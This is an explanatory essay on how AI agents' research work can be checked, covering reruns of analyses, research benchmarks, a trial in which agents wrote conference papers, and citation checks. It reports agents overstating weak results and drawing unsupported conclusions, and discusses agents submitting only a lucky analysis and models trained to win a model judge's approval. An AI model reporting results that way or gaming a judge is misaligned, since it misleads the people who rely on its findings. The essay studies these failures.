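This way of grading works like the canaries that people planted by hand in Redmine. Experts put their judgement into criteria beforehand, and the benchmark can then grade any number of attempts. This work takes 40 hours per task, which makes sense for a benchmark that many companies will use, but hardly for a change that takes an afternoon. The experts also have to be careful about their own reference solutions. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the one the project adopted, often because reviewers found mistakes in unusual cases. One automated review found a security vulnerability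 in a project's own code.

### Rerunning an analysis

Suppose an agent reports that a tutoring scheme raised exam scores by 12 points. It submits a spreadsheet of 200 pupils' scores and the code that compares them. A validator reruns the code and gets 12, so the arithmetic is right and the agent didn't make up the final number.

The rerun gives 12 every time, even if the agent made up the spreadsheet. It also gives 12 if the data is genuine but the keenest pupils signed up for tutoring and would have done better anyway, or if the scheme worked at one school and the report recommends it for the whole country. Exploits are easier to check because the validator can start the target itself and watch the effect happen, whereas it can't observe exams that the pupils took months ago.

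Rerunning an analysis on the same data also reproduces statistical flukes. Researchers often accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. An agent that tries 20 independent analyses where there is nothing to find has a 64% chance of getting at least one such result, by the same formula as for repeated false proofs. If it submits only that analysis, the validator will get the same result and confirm it. Testing on new data would expose most of these flukes, and a complete record of the agent's analyses might too.

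Agents can now do much of this mechanical work themselves. CORE-Bench, from 2024, automatically scores them on reproducing published studies from the original code and data. If an agent's claim is a prediction, a validator can also hold back part of the data, as it would a canary, and check how well the agent predicts the missing values. MLE-Bench scores agents on 75 data science competitions, using the competitions' own measures. However, predicting which pupils will do well doesn't show that tutoring helped them, and hidden data won't settle that second claim if keen pupils are overrepresented there too.

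### Six days to write a research paper

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research that no program can score. Two groups of researchers had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published them, so agents could not look up the answers. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for experiments. The original researchers, who had already spent months on the question, then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

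The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers objected to unprincipled choices of data and experiments, and wrote that conclusions "did not follow from the evidence". Rerunning the code would not have revealed these problems. The agents had tested their ideas on small datasets, some synthetic or picked by hand, and had presented weak negative results as real findings.

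The agents also made little use of good criticism. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the researchers made later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. A model judge can evidently spot bad research in some cases, but this helps little if the agent cannot act on the verdict.

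The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents draw unsupported conclusions. But repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so the result isn't limited to one model.

Ordinary peer review would have hidden the paper's authorship from the reviewers, but it is unreliable. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and Kirgis and colleagues note that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the successful ones. In one openly reported trial, three papers by the AI Scientist-v2 system were submitted to a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above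 the acceptance threshold.

### Checking citations

A program can only partly check claims about what other people have written. It can confirm that a cited source exists and contains a quotation word for word, which is enough to catch an invented reference. These checks don't establish whether the source supports the claim, because that depends on what the source means.

Someone might write that most of the tests in SWE-bench Verified are broken and cite OpenAI's audit of the benchmark, which found that "59.4% of the audited problems have flawed test cases". A program that checks only whether the source exists and contains the quotation would accept this citation. But the audit covered 138 problems that a model had struggled with, so the quotation doesn't support a claim about the other 362. A language model that reads the whole source could catch this mistake, though it might also misread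 the source.

### Is the gap between checkable and open-ended work growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that there is "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". They expect models to keep improving quickly, but point out that most evaluations of progress towards AI automating its own research use tasks where success is easy to verify.

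Such a gap may exist because reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt, and a program can supply one for a proof or a piece of code. Rewarding a good choice of research question is much harder, because nobody may know for years whether the choice was good. Developers can use a language model as the judge, but then they risk training their model to get high scores from the judge rather than to choose good questions.

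Their main evidence is the trial with the two rejected papers, which all three of them worked on. METR's results from November 2026 give some independent support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are still worse at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

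OpenAI's own figures from that month are the best evidence on the other side. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Those coding tasks should be some of the most checkable work in the company, because a program can time the software and compare its output. Supervising a training run seems to need more judgement, yet the agents did far better at it. If that result holds up, whether a task is checkable is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. But OpenAI may have chosen monitoring tasks with a known right answer, which would make them checkable too, and the company still describes people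 as central to its research.

In mathematics, Lean could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it can't determine which approach is worth a month's work. Alpöge guided the search, but credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Training on problems with checkable answers may therefore also improve some of the judgement needed to solve them.

There is fairly good evidence for a gap, but weaker evidence that it is growing, because showing growth requires results on the same open-ended tasks at different times. The existing comparisons also don't separate open-endedness from duration, since the rejected papers were more open-ended and took much longer than most automatically scored tasks. An agent might fail at six days of work because it loses track of its plan, and the two agents did forget instructions about deadlines and length.

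Even with a smaller gap, people would need to check the work. An agent that excelled at open-ended research would still produce conclusions that no program could confirm, so readers would need another reason to trust them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the trial with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. The results should show whether agents are at least drawing fewer conclusions that their own evidence doesn't support.
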